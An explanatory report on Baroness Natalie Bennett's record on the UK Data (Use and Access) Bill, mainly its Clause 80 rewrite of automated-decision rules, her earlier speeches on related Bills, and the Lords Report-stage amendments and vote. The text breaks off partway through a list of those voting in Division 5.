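# Natalie Bennett and the Data (Use and Access) Bill: automated decisions, data rights and government use of personal data

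## The Bill, the change to automated decisions, and Bennett's position in the Lords

The Data (Use and Access) Bill was a UK government Bill of 2024–25 on how companies and public bodies may hold, share and use data. One of its 138 clauses loosened the limits on decisions that a machine alone makes about a person. Natalie Bennett, who sits in the House of Lords as Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, voted on the Bill. She was one of two Green Party members of the House at the time.

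Bennett led the Green Party of England and Wales from 2012 to 2016, after five years as editor of the Guardian Weekly, according to the UK Parliament's page *Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle*. She received her peerage through Theresa May's resignation list. She joined Jenny Jones, until then the party's only peer, as Cuff reported in *Natalie Bennett becomes second Green in the Lords*. (Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the Labour minister in charge of the Bill, is a different Jones.) In mid-2026 the UK Parliament's *Lords membership* page still listed two Greens, against 242 Conservatives and 215 Labour members in a House of 767. The two Greens therefore cannot carry an amendment without votes from other members.

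The evidence of Bennett's position on this Bill is mainly her votes. Nineteen peers spoke at Second Reading, the opening general debate, on 19 November 2024, and the Parallel Parliament transcript has no speech by her. She had spoken at the same stage of the earlier Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (the 2023–24 Bill), as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Debate* (2023).

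### What the Bill covered and how it passed

The Bill had eight parts, and most of them had nothing to do with automated decisions. Part 1 gave ministers powers to set up "smart data" schemes, which let customers have a supplier pass their data to another firm, as open banking already does. Part 2 created a government register of digital identity providers. Part 3 gave a national map of underground pipes and cables a legal basis, and Part 4 allowed electronic registers of births and deaths. Part 5 covered data protection and privacy. Part 6 replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, with a new Information Commission. Part 7 covered IT standards for health and social care, smart meter licences, researchers' access to data from online platforms, and the preservation of online data after a child's death. Part 8 contained the usual final provisions.

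Baroness Jones told the Lords that the Bill would generate £10 billion over ten years. Lord Vaux of Harrowden, a crossbencher (a peer with no party), replied that the impact assessment contained no figures for the costs or benefits of smart data. The Bill covers so much that Bennett's vote on one part is no evidence of her view on another.

The 2023–24 Bill fell when the 2024 general election was called. Wilkins (2025), in *The Data (Use and Access) Bill is introduced*, describes its successor as essentially a revised version. The new Labour government left out several of the more disputed measures, including the plan to replace data protection officers and the power to obtain bank account information about benefit claimants, which it intended to bring back in a separate Bill. It kept the change to automated decisions. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, said at Second Reading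 that Clause 80 was very similar to Clause 14 of the old Bill, apart from one sub-paragraph. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Notes* (2024) to the new Bill refer to "clause 14" in the commentary on Clause 80, apparently left over from the old Bill.

Ministers introduced the Bill in the Lords on 23 October 2024. Committee stage took up much of December, and peers reached Clause 80 on 16 December, according to Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who tabled amendments to it. Report stage, when the whole House debates amendments and can vote on them, began on 21 January 2025, with a second sitting scheduled for 28 January, according to Sex Matters' briefing *Data (Use and Access) Bill*. In the Commons, committee stage opened on 4 March, and report and third reading were both on 7 May. The two Houses then disagreed, and MPs considered messages from the Lords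 on 14 May, 22 May and 3 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. This exchange, known as ping-pong, ended on 11 June, and the Bill received Royal Assent on 19 June, according to A&O Shearman's *Data (Use and Access) Act gets Royal Assent* (2025).

### Why Grand Committee produces no voting record

After Second Reading, the Lords sent the Bill to a Grand Committee, which sits outside the main chamber and which any peer may attend. According to the UK Parliament's guide to Lords procedure, no votes may take place there. Any member can table an amendment and speak to it, but the committee can change a Bill only by unanimity, so a single objection, including one from the minister, defeats an amendment.

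If a peer presses an amendment to a decision and the committee rejects it, nobody may table the same amendment again at Report. It is therefore sensible for a peer who meets opposition to make the case, listen to the minister's answer, withdraw the amendment and return to the subject in January, when the House can vote.

This leaves two kinds of evidence of a peer's position in December 2024, speeches and names on amendments. If a peer neither spoke nor signed an amendment in Grand Committee, the record does not show whether they supported Clause 80, opposed it or were indifferent. The Lords publish the names of those who vote Content (for) and Not Content (against) in divisions, but there were no divisions on this Bill before Report, so Bennett's voting record on it can start no earlier than 21 January 2025.

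### Article 22 before the Bill

Clause 80 replaced Article 22 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2020), or UK GDPR, the version of EU data protection law that the UK kept after Brexit. Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that had a legal or similarly significant effect on them, such as the refusal of a loan or a job. Here, a "significant decision" is one with such an effect, and a "solely automated decision" is one with no meaningful human involvement.

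Both elements had to be present. The regulator makes the point with advertising in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*: a firm that profiles its customers to choose which adverts to send them is making decisions about them, but Article 22 restricted such decisions only where no human took part and the effect was serious. (Profiling is the use of automated processing to evaluate things about a person, such as how likely she is to repay a debt.)

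Although the drafters worded Article 22 as an individual right, in practice it worked as a prohibition with exceptions. An organisation could take a significant decision by machine alone in three cases:

- the decision was necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- domestic law required or authorised it, and also laid down suitable safeguards;
- the person had given explicit consent.

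Where the organisation relied on a contract or consent, it had to let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Section 14 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* set out the safeguards for decisions authorised by law.

The rules were stricter for special category data, which includes data on health, ethnicity and religion. As well as meeting one of the three exceptions, the organisation needed suitable protective measures and either explicit consent to the use of that data or a reason of substantial public interest.

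So the organisation had to identify an exception before automating the decision. Baroness Jones complained that firms could not tell when the exceptions applied, and that some had responded by adding a token human to the process.

### Clause 80, step by step

Clause 80 removed Article 22 and put four new Articles, 22A to 22D, in its place.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. The word "meaningful" was not in Article 22. A decision should therefore still fall under the rules if an employee just clicks "confirm" on whatever the software produces. An organisation judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The definition of a significant decision is unchanged.

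Article 22B still restricts significant decisions that rest even partly on special category data. Organisations may take these decisions solely by automated means only if the person has given explicit consent, or if the decision is both necessary for a contract (or required or authorised by law) and justified by substantial public interest. Article 22B also bars organisations from relying on "recognised legitimate interests" to take any significant decision solely by automated means. This new legal basis, created elsewhere in the Bill, lets an organisation use personal data for a listed purpose, such as crime prevention, without weighing its own interests against those of the person.

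Everything else becomes generally lawful. In its written evidence on the Bill, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, described this as removing the existing right for all decisions except those using special category data. That is a fair account of the restriction, though the safeguards reach further than it does. Article 22C applies to every solely automated significant decision that uses personal data, and requires the organisation to have measures in place that:

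- give the person information about the decision;
- enable her to make representations about it;
- enable her to obtain human intervention;
- enable her to contest it.

Lord Vaux said at Second Reading that he understood the safeguards to apply only where special category data was involved, and asked the minister to correct him if he was wrong. The Bill's text does not limit the safeguards in this way. The new Article adds a duty to give information about the decision to the minimum list in old Article 22, but does not expressly require the organisation to give reasons. Several peers wanted a right to a personal explanation.

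Article 22D lets the Secretary of State adjust these rules by regulations, which both Houses must approve. Regulations can specify whether a described kind of case involves meaningful human involvement, and whether a described effect counts as "similarly significant". The department's stated reason was that technology and public expectations change. A separate power lets ministers add to the safeguards in Article 22C, specify how and when organisations must act, or rule that a practice falls short, but they cannot amend the Article itself.

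The power over definitions has no such limit and is the more important of the two. If a minister specified that a manager who checks a daily sample of a system's refusals is meaningfully involved in all of them, those refusals would no longer be solely automated decisions in law. The restriction on special category data and the four safeguards would then stop applying to them, even though the wording of those provisions had not changed.

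Clause 80 also rewrote the parallel rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies. Under these rules, only decisions with an adverse effect count as significant, and a contract can never justify the use of sensitive data. An authority may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as national security or protecting an investigation, but only if it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A person may therefore get a human review without being told of the decision or given a chance to respond to it.

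### One loan refusal under both rules

Suppose a lender's software turns down a loan application and nobody at the lender looks at it. Lord Holmes used loans as one of his examples in Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill*. Suppose first that the software uses only income data.

Under the old Article 22, the lender had to justify automating the decision. Its most natural argument was that automation was necessary for entering into a loan contract. Being quicker or cheaper was not enough to make automation necessary, so a lender whose staff could easily have read the applications had a weaker argument, and might have done better to ask applicants for explicit consent. If no exception applied, the lender had to involve a person in the decision, whether or not the applicant could show that the software had got her case wrong.

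Under Clause 80 the lender needs no exception. It must still have an ordinary legal basis for using the income data (any except recognised legitimate interests), and it must be able to show that the four safeguards work: that it told the applicant about the decision, and that she could respond, reach a human being and contest the result. It does not have to explain why it used a machine to decide. The applicant must then ask for a human and say what is wrong with the refusal. Lord Davies of Brixton, a Labour peer, objected to this shift from companies justifying automation to individuals enforcing their rights.

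Suppose the software also uses health data, such as a record of a long illness that lowers the applicant's score. Under old Article 22, the lender needed one of the three exceptions, and also explicit consent or substantial public interest for the health data. Under Clause 80, the burden stays with the lender. It must have explicit consent, or show both that the decision is necessary for the contract (or required or authorised by law) and that substantial public interest justifies it. A commercial lender would struggle to find a substantial public interest in an ordinary loan refusal, so under either regime it would probably have to ask the applicant for explicit consent.

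The lender may even need wider consent than before. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires a decision that relies on consent to be based *entirely* on personal data whose processing the applicant has explicitly agreed to, which would include her income as well as her illness. Under the old Article 22, a lender could arguably have relied on the contract for the income data and sought consent for the health data alone. If the applicant refuses, the lender can involve a person who has a real say in the decision. It can also delete the health field and run the software again. The general permission then applies, so the lender no longer needs her consent to automate the decision.

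## Bennett's arguments in debates on other Bills, 2023 to 2025

Bennett explained her reasoning on automated decisions in March 2024, in a debate on Clause 14 of the 2023–24 Bill, the forerunner of Clause 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Bill. At the earlier Bill's Second Reading, on 19 December 2023, she did not mention Clause 14 and spoke mainly about bank accounts, late amendments, elections, police data and health records. She discussed AI again in 2025, in debate on the Employment Rights Bill.

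### The bank accounts of benefit claimants

Clause 128 and Schedule 11 of the 2023–24 Bill would have let the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the benefits system, send banks an "account information notice". The bank would have had to search for accounts that received benefit payments and showed some sign of fraud or error, such as savings above the limit for that benefit. It would then have passed the matches to the DWP, even if nobody had previously suspected the account holders of anything.

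At Second Reading, Bennett spoke directly after Lord Sikka, a Labour peer who had devoted most of his speech to this power, and said she shared his concerns. According to Parallel Parliament, she called it "a historic moment, for all the wrong reasons", with the government prying into millions of private lives and "no evidence that it is in any way necessary". She said the biggest problem with benefits was the money left unclaimed, or unpaid because of the department's errors. She also asked what the Bill did about economic crime in the City of London, citing a former head of tax at the law firm Freshfields who had told a Frankfurt court that week that he had glossed over the illegal use of his advice.

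Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister in charge of the Bill, mentioned the power only briefly in his opening speech that day, according to Connected by Data's summary of the debate, *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. DWP set out the government's full case the following May in *Committee response* (2024), a letter to peers from its Lords minister. The department estimated benefit fraud at £6.4 billion in 2022/23, with another £2 billion overpaid in error, and expected the power to save up to £600 million by 2028/29. It said that earnings data from the tax authority had already "virtually eradicated" earnings-related fraud and error among employees on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. It wanted a similar check on savings, using data that only the banks could supply.

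So the government did have some evidence of need, and Bennett's claim of "no evidence" goes too far. The argument that the power was disproportionate is stronger. Kidron, Clement-Jones, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2024), in *Joint letter from Parliamentarians*, wrote that on the government's own figures the power would recoup about 3% of welfare fraud, while banks would have to sift tens of millions of accounts. They pointed out that the department could already examine the bank statements of fraud suspects. The department cited the Information Commissioner's view that the aim was legitimate and that he knew of no less intrusive way to achieve it, while the parliamentarians cited his concern that the power was too broad and disproportionate. These views are compatible, and together they mean that Bennett's objection holds, but in a narrower form than she gave it.

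Her claim about unclaimed benefits is harder to assess because she gave no figure and did not separate unclaimed benefits from underpayments. People who never apply for a benefit lose money without any mistake by the department, whereas underpayments are often its fault. Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on benefits and financial mass surveillance powers in the DPDI Bill* (2024) blamed the department for record underpayments. That supports part of her point, but record underpayments could still be smaller than £8 billion of overpayments. Lord Davies of Brixton later raised a more practical version of the argument, asking whether bank checks would discourage pensioners from claiming pension credit. The department replied that it did not expect them to.

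Bennett returned to the power in Grand Committee on 22 April 2024, when she said that she "entirely" agreed with a proposal by Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, to remove Clause 128. Bennett called it "the spying clause". She also asked whether the power could reach overseas accounts, and whether claimants would move their money into them. If they did, the checks would miss the people most determined to hide savings. According to Parallel Parliament, Kidron thanked Baroness Chakrabarti, Lord Clement-Jones and Lord Kamall for their support. Bennett was not among them, and she did not sign the parliamentarians' letter, although Catherine Rowett, the Green Party's welfare spokesperson, did.

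The department rejected the description of the power as spying. In its letter, it promised to tell claimants about the power, to ask for little more than a name, a date of birth and the eligibility rule in question, and to leave the final decision on any payment to a human. It conceded that banks might also send data about landlords and others who received payments on a claimant's behalf. Telling claimants about the power does make "spying" a poor description, but it does not answer the objection in principle to searching people's accounts without suspicion, which does not depend on how much fraud the search finds.

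### Late amendments, elections and other data

In December 2023 Bennett also objected to how the government had made the Bill. Camrose had said that it was "codesigned all the way". She replied that 260 amendments at Report stage in the Commons did not look like codesign, and compared the Bill to the Procurement Bill, where peers had also faced a flood of amendments. The bank-account power was one of the late additions. Camrose had offered a partial defence in his opening speech, saying that the Bill as amended had double the estimated economic benefit, £10.6 billion over ten years. That defends the content of the amendments but doesn't answer her complaint that nobody had had time to examine them. Her complaint is among the best-supported points in her speech, since the number of amendments was on record and peers from several parties made the same objection.

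She praised Kidron's speech on children and technology in schools. Bennett argued that teachers and nursery nurses could not read the fine print of every app, so the government had to set standards strong enough for them to use an approved product with confidence. She also agreed with Kidron that more data should be available for the public good, and suggested that community groups and local councils could use it.

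Bennett drew on a briefing from the campaign group Rights and Security International when she spoke about police data. Clauses 28 and 30 would have let the government exempt police forces from many data protection duties when they worked with the intelligence services. A Commons minister had called the provisions "helpful" and "efficient". Bennett said that a government interfering with rights should at least claim that the interference was "proportionate" and "necessary". Her argument was about the standard ministers had to meet, so it did not depend on evidence that the police had misused data.

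Hospitals and researchers often strip names and other details from patient data, but someone with a very rare disease in a known area may still be identifiable. Citing a briefing from Understanding Patient Data, Bennett said that the Bill's new definition seemed to depend on the judgment and knowledge of whoever held the data. Camrose (2024) denied this in a letter to peers, though he was answering Lord Bassam of Brighton, a Labour spokesman, rather than Bennett. He wrote that the holder's intentions were irrelevant and that the test was whether the holder, or someone likely to obtain the data, could identify the person by reasonable means. This answers Bennett's use of the word "subjective", but part of her concern remains, because the result still depends on who holds the data and what they can reasonably do with it.

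Bennett came closest to Labour on the clauses about elections. Clause 114 would have let ministers change the direct marketing rules for "democratic engagement", and parties could have targeted anyone aged 14 or over. On 25 March 2024 Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then in opposition, proposed removing Clauses 114 and 115. Bennett told the Committee that she agreed with every word and would have signed if she had noticed in time. She asked whether the clauses covered non-partisan appeals to vote, or a charity's campaign against a nuclear power station. Camrose replied that they covered work to increase turnout as well as campaigning and fundraising (Parallel Parliament, 2024). He said the freedom was needed by parties, elected representatives and permitted participants in referendums, which did not clearly include the charity in her example.

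Bennett sometimes argued for making data more open. Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* records that she signed Lord Clement-Jones's Amendment 252, which would have made the government publish the country's address data free for anyone to use. Royal Mail owned the main address file, and she thought its charges could keep a new firm from competing with Amazon. Camrose answered that more than 50,000 organisations already used the data, at prices from 1.68p per address. She pointed out that the number of users did not show how many had gone without. Her own Amendment 195A, which she withdrew after the debate, would have let ministers require businesses to disclose the energy and carbon intensity of their products.

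### Amendment 38A and the human in the loop

The debate on Clause 14 began later on 25 March 2024. Bennett spoke chiefly to Amendment 38A, which she alone had tabled. Its wording was more definite than the Bill's "meaningful human involvement". It specified that "a human interpreted, assessed, and was able to intervene in the decision", and in any information behind it, according to the official amendment paper, UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. The amendment appears to have added this to the factors an organisation had to consider when judging whether human involvement was meaningful.

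For example, a benefits officer who sees only a score and an "approve" button intervenes by pressing the button, but she has not assessed the information behind the score and perhaps could not have changed it. Bennett's wording would have counted against calling the officer's involvement meaningful. The decision would then more probably have been treated as solely automated, and the safeguards for such decisions would have applied.

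Amendment 38A would have required less than Bennett called for in her speech. She said that "we need to have a human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decision. The amendment would have addressed token involvement, but it would not have required real involvement in every case, because it left Clause 14's general permission for solely automated decisions in place. An organisation that used no special category data could still have removed the officer entirely and offered human review afterwards.

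She gave several examples:

- Horizon, the faulty Post Office accounting system whose figures led to wrongful prosecutions, which Lord Bassam had already raised;
- Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used data matching to demand repayments from benefit recipients, many of whom did not owe the money;
- a woman over 80 who had gone through several government departments without getting the national insurance number she needed for her pension;
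- autonomous weapons, where she wanted the UK to commit itself to human control.

Robodebt fits her argument best, because automation there replaced checks that staff had once made. Horizon fits less well, because people decided to prosecute the sub-postmasters, and their involvement did not prevent the prosecutions because they trusted the computer. The case supports her demand that the human examine the underlying information, but it also suggests how hard that is to secure through a legal definition. Bennett did not say that a machine had made any decision about the woman without a number, and human officials can also send people back and forth without resolving their problem.

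Bennett credited the law reform group JUSTICE for evidence on discrimination but did not go through its examples. In its *Briefing on Clause 14* (2024), JUSTICE argued that limiting the restriction to special category data would miss much of the harm, because sex is not special category data and an address can stand in for ethnicity. It cited COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. COMPAS did not use race as an input, but the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. JUSTICE also cited an Amazon recruitment tool that had no field for sex but began to discriminate against women. It quoted the government's own equality assessment, in which the government accepted that automated decisions had historically done disproportionate harm to people with protected characteristics.

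This is good evidence that Clause 14 drew its line in the wrong place. It is weaker evidence for having a human in the loop, since with COMPAS a judge makes the decision and the software only assists. Bennett's case for a human in the loop rested on two claims of her own. The first was that a person can notice when data looks wrong, for which she cited no study. The second was that human beings can understand and sympathise with one another as "big data" cannot. This is a principle, which she tied to the word "human-centric" in the Bletchley declaration on AI, which the UK signed in 2023.

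Kidron expressed sympathy with Bennett's amendment. Camrose answered it together with Amendment 40, from Baroness Jones, which required a competent reviewer with authority to change the decision. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024), he called both "unnecessary" because meaningful involvement would vary with the context and ministers could define it later by regulations. He described both as requiring a competent person, although Bennett's text did not mention competence. He also did not address her main purpose, which was to have Parliament define meaningful involvement in the Bill rather than leave it to a minister. She did not move the amendment, and the Committee took no decision on it.

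### What the next Bill kept

Committee stage finished on 24 April 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Lords concludes detailed check of Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2024). The general election then ended the Bill before Report stage, so the Lords never voted on anything in it that Bennett had opposed.

The Data (Use and Access) Bill that October left out several provisions Bennett had criticised. Labour dropped the bank-account power, the clauses on political marketing and the new definition of identifiable data, but kept the provisions on police work with the intelligence services. In March 2024 Jones and Bassam had wanted a competent human reviewer and a personal explanation for anyone affected by an automated decision. But by November Jones was the minister defending Clause 80, whose text required neither.

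The bank-account power returned in January 2025 in the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill, under the name "eligibility verification". Bennett's speeches of December 2023 and April 2024 were about the Conservative version. The reasons she gave would also apply to much of Labour's version, but the speeches are not evidence of what she said or did about it.

### AI and monitoring at work

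The Employment Rights Bill was Labour's main measure to strengthen workers' rights. Bennett welcomed it at Second Reading as a modest rebalancing of power between workers and employers. In Committee in 2025, she added her name to Lord Holmes's amendments 294 and 298 and tabled her own amendment, 323B.

Holmes presented his amendments as a package and explained most of them by theme rather than by number. According to Parallel Parliament, he asked for AI principles in law, an AI officer for employers that used the technology, and control by workers over the use of their data. Workers would also have known when software was making decisions about them, been able to opt out, and had a right to a human explanation. Bennett signed two of the amendments, so she supported part of this programme, though she said she was speaking mainly to her own proposal. Holmes complained that the government refused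 to pass a general AI law and then told peers that each Bill was the wrong place for AI.

Amendment 323B would have required a review of the electronic monitoring of workers, to be published within 12 months. Bennett wanted the review to look at other countries because multinational companies sold these systems and often used them too. She told the House that "the time for talk is over", an odd argument for an amendment that asked for a review and that she herself called "quite a modest step". Her point about multinationals is a sensible reason to look abroad, but it does not show how much harm monitoring does, which the review would have had to find out.

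The Employment Rights Act 2025 contains none of the three amendments. Holmes told the House at Report, in *Amendment 111ZA*, that recruitment still had no regulator responsible for AI, and that applicants might never know software had left them off a shortlist. He also still called for workers' informed consent before anyone used their data.

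## The attempts to strengthen safeguards on automated decisions

Peers who wanted tighter rules on automated decisions had their main chance to change Clause 80 on 21 January 2025, the first day of Report. They tabled eleven amendments on the subject, but only Amendment 26 went to a vote. Bennett voted for it, and it was defeated. She did not speak in that day's debate on the Bill, according to Hansard, and she had not spoken at Second Reading. Her name is on none of the first 37 amendments in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Marshalled List of Amendments* (2025), which include all those on Clause 80. These documents do not cover Grand Committee in December 2024, so they do not show whether she spoke or signed any amendments there.

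### The argument over Clause 80

In Hansard's *Second Reading*, Baroness Jones argued that Article 22 was unclear and that Clause 80 set out the safeguards much more plainly. She was ill by January, so Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, took her place at Report. He told peers that the word "meaningful" would stop organisations from avoiding the rules by having an employee give a decision a cursory check.

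Vallance also said that the ICO's guidance already required this. The regulator's interpretation is that someone must review the decision and be free to alter it before it takes effect, and the Bill did not change that. Clause 80 therefore gives an existing test firmer legal backing. This is useful because guidance does not bind a court, but an organisation that already followed the guidance would have no new duty.

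Lord Clement-Jones objected that the Bill left individuals to enforce their rights instead of requiring companies to show why automation was permissible. Viscount Colville of Culross, a crossbencher, had said at Second Reading that he preferred the old arrangement because it made organisations think hard before they automated anything. Lord Holmes had added that people cannot assert a right if they do not know that software made the decision.

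The government can fairly answer Holmes that Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person about the decision, except in some police cases. It has no comparable answer to Colville, because under Clause 80 most organisations no longer have to justify automating decisions.

On clarity, Clement-Jones replied that the Bill itself created uncertainty because it did not properly define "meaningful human involvement" or a "significant effect". The government's argument has another weakness, because ministers could have redrafted the exceptions in Article 22 if they were hard to apply, and still required organisations to meet one.

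The critics' examples vary in how well they support their case. Colville cited the algorithm that predicted A-level results during the pandemic, which he said used no special category data and got too many results wrong. This shows that ordinary data can lead to serious harm, but Article 22 was already law in 2020 and did not prevent it. Clement-Jones cited three police systems that he said had discriminatory effects: HART, which predicted reoffending; PredPol, which helped allocate officers by postcode; and the gangs matrix, an intelligence database. Officers generally decided what to do with the output of such systems, so many of the decisions were probably not solely automated. If so, neither Article 22 nor Clause 80 would have covered them.

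### The amendments

The table lists the amendments to Clause 80 and the related amendments on assigning data rights. The sponsors' names come from the Marshalled List and the outcomes from Hansard.

| Amendment | Proposed change | Sponsors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Let customers assign their data rights under smart data schemes | Kidron, Russell of Liverpool | Withdrawn |
| 3, 4 | Include "data communities" in those schemes and define them | Kidron, Clement-Jones | Not moved |
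| 25 | General right to assign data rights to a data community | Kidron, Clement-Jones | Not moved |
| 26 | Five principles for AI in automated decisions | Camrose, Markham | Lost, 79 to 112 |
| 27 | Automated decisions about children only in their best interests | Kidron, Clement-Jones, Stevenson, Harding | Not moved |
| 28 | Safeguards for "predominantly" automated decisions | Clement-Jones, Kidron | Not moved |
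| 29 | Remove ministers' power over "meaningful" involvement | Clement-Jones | Not moved |
| 30 | No consent by under-18s to automated use of sensitive data | Kidron, Clement-Jones, Stevenson | Not moved |
| 31 | Guidance on obtaining explicit consent | Camrose, Markham | Not moved |
| 32 | Human reviewer with competence and authority | Camrose, Markham | Not moved |
| 33 | Remove Clause 80 | Clement-Jones | Withdrawn |
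| 34 | Public register of algorithms, with explanations and audits | Clement-Jones | Not moved |
| 35 | Published yearly evaluation (an amendment to 34) | Freeman, Clement-Jones | Fell with 34 |
| 36 | Definition of meaningful involvement within six months | Clement-Jones, Kidron, Colville | Not moved |

### How much a human must do

Amendment 28 would have replaced "solely" with "predominantly", so that the safeguards in Article 22C covered decisions based predominantly on automated processing. For example, a benefits officer might read each file but follow the software's recommendation nearly every time. If her involvement is meaningful, Clause 80 gives the claimant none of the four safeguards, whereas Amendment 28 would probably have given the claimant all of them.

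Vallance said that organisations would not know when the safeguards applied, and that some might give up useful systems as a result. Viscount Camrose, by then speaking for the Conservative opposition, agreed and preferred a binary test, in which a decision either had meaningful human involvement or did not. The amendment left "predominantly" undefined, so the objection has some force. But "meaningful" is also a matter of degree, so the binary test would still require someone to decide how much involvement is enough.

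Clement-Jones's Amendment 29 would have removed the Secretary of State's power to specify when human involvement in a decision is meaningful. At Second Reading, Colville had described how a minister might misuse a related power over what counts as a significant decision. He said regulations could exclude interim decisions, so that software could suspend a person's Universal Credit during a fraud investigation without the protections applying.

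Vallance defended the powers as a way to provide legal certainty later, after consulting the ICO. He gave the example of a deadline for organisations to provide a human reviewer. But ministers could set that deadline under their separate power over the safeguards, so the example did not justify keeping the power that Amendment 29 would have removed.

Amendment 36 would have required the Secretary of State to produce a definition with the ICO or explain why none was needed. Camrose was fairly sympathetic to it. Colville signed it but worried that a government might write a weak definition. He wanted a reviewer who understood how the system had reached its decision and had the authority to respond to it. The amendment did not specify the definition's legal force. Bennett's Amendment 38A to the 2023–24 Bill would have gone further by describing the human's role in the law itself.

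In March 2024 Camrose, then the minister, rejected a call from Jones, then on Labour's front bench, for a competent reviewer with power to change an automated decision. In opposition, he proposed much the same thing in Amendment 32, and Labour's minister told him it was unnecessary because the ICO's guidance already required "authority and competence". The amendment appears, from its position in the clause, to have covered only law enforcement, although Camrose introduced it as a general protection.

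### Decisions about children

Amendment 27 would have barred significant automated decisions about anyone who was, or might be, a child, unless the provider was satisfied that the decision was in the child's best interests. Camrose supported it. Vallance said it would cause "operational confusion" about when organisations could automate. He did not elaborate, but one difficulty may be the phrase "may be a child", because a business that does not know its customers' ages would have to check them or treat every customer as a possible child. Vallance made a similar point about Amendment 22, Kidron's broader duty to protect children's data, saying that many small organisations could not tell age groups apart.

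Kidron did not press her amendments on children after Vallance accepted that she could bring one back at Third Reading, the last stage in the Lords. She was less sure about Amendment 30, telling the House that its exact wording might not be the answer. Vallance took it to apply to law enforcement bodies, which seldom rely on consent. On that reading, it would not have affected decisions by schools or apps.

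### Public bodies and their algorithms

Amendment 34 covered any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, so it would have reached many systems that Clause 80 does not. A public authority would have had to list each system on a public register before using it, give the people affected a personalised explanation, monitor the results and arrange regular audits. The government already had a forerunner of the register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, but departments were required to publish records under it only by government policy, not by statute. Colville had told the House in November that only nine reports existed, while the Public Law Project's register listed at least 55 additional tools.

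The government published 14 more records on 17 December. Baroness Freeman of Steventon, a crossbencher, had read them and reported her findings in the debate. The record for a Department for Business and Trade tool that finds exporters named a method of testing its predictions but gave no results, and referred readers to a web page that the public could not open. The record for a trial of object detection in Cambridgeshire gave an average precision of 43.5%, based on the supplier's own tests. Freeman's Amendment 35 would have required authorities to evaluate each system in the setting where they used it and publish the results every year.

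Vallance conceded that the records were not yet good enough. He said that a new government digital centre would offer departments rigorous testing of models before release. When Freeman asked whether the results would be public, he replied that he expected the government to publish as much as it could. This was weaker than her amendment because departments could choose whether to use the service, and nobody promised to publish the results.

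### Assigning data rights to a group

Kidron's Amendments 2 to 4 and 25 would have let people enforce their data rights together by assigning them to a "data community", which would use those rights on its members' behalf. Her example was gig workers who suspect that a platform underpays them. A driver who obtains only his own records learns little about how the platform treats everyone else, whereas an expert with the records of several hundred drivers can compare them.

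Camrose asked what prevented people from doing this already. Lord Leong, for the government, said that UK data protection law did not stop people authorising others to exercise "certain rights" for them, though he accepted that there might be barriers in practice. Kidron had already described a case in which more than 300 Uber drivers needed years of effort and a special agreement between the company and the ICO before they could combine their data. The case answers Camrose's question well because it shows that a group can have the right in law and still struggle to use it.

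Leong offered a call for evidence within weeks and a meeting with officials the following week. Kidron complained that a meeting after the Report debate was too late to be useful, but withdrew Amendment 2 and did not move the others. Bennett had favoured giving community groups more access to data when she spoke on the 2023–24 Bill, but she did not sign these amendments or speak on them at Report.

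### The promised code of practice

Clement-Jones tabled Amendment 33, which would have removed Clause 80, to get a commitment from the minister. In response, Vallance committed the government to making regulations requiring the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and solely automated decisions, as an early priority once the Bill became law. The code would include guidance on protecting children. Vallance would not settle the rest of its contents in advance, but said the ICO would be expected to take account of the debate.

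Clement-Jones withdrew the amendment. He still thought Clause 80 was probably the weakest part of the Bill, but said the code would go a considerable way towards repairing it. The code could help clarify what counts as human involvement, where organisations most needed practical advice. But a code on complying with Clause 80 cannot restore the requirement the clause removed, so it did not address his objection about the burden on individuals.

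### Amendment 26 and the meaning of "due regard"

Camrose's Amendment 26 applied where an automated decision-making process involved AI. It required the "AI programme" to have due regard for five principles:

- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress.

The principles came from the previous government's White Paper on AI. Camrose argued that detailed rules would soon be out of date, whereas principles would last. The government had not yet introduced an AI Bill, and he thought such a Bill might cover only the main AI laboratories. Clause 80 could then be the only AI-specific law for most organisations using AI.

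Neither the amendment nor the debate defined "due regard". The phrase also appears in the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which the courts have treated as a duty to consider certain aims properly, not to achieve them. If the courts had read Amendment 26 the same way, a lender using AI to assess loans would have had to consider whether it could explain a refusal, whether the model was fair and who was responsible for its errors, but it could still have refused a loan without a full explanation. The amendment neither required human involvement nor restored the old list of exceptions.

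The drafting was also odd, because a computer program cannot have regard for a principle. Camrose said in his speech that the duty would fall on the organisations using the data, and a court would presumably have tried to read it that way.

Vallance agreed with the principles but did not want a second set alongside those already in data protection law. Camrose had said that an organisation could comply with the existing principles and still breach the new ones. Vallance said he could not see how, and Camrose gave no example. Robustness is perhaps the most likely example. Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and secure, but it deals less with whether a model keeps working when circumstances change.

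### Division 5

The House voted at 9.34 pm and rejected the amendment by 112 votes to 79. According to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), the Contents were:

- 70 Conservatives;
- four crossbenchers, including Kidron and Freeman;
- the Bishop of Manchester;
- Bennett;
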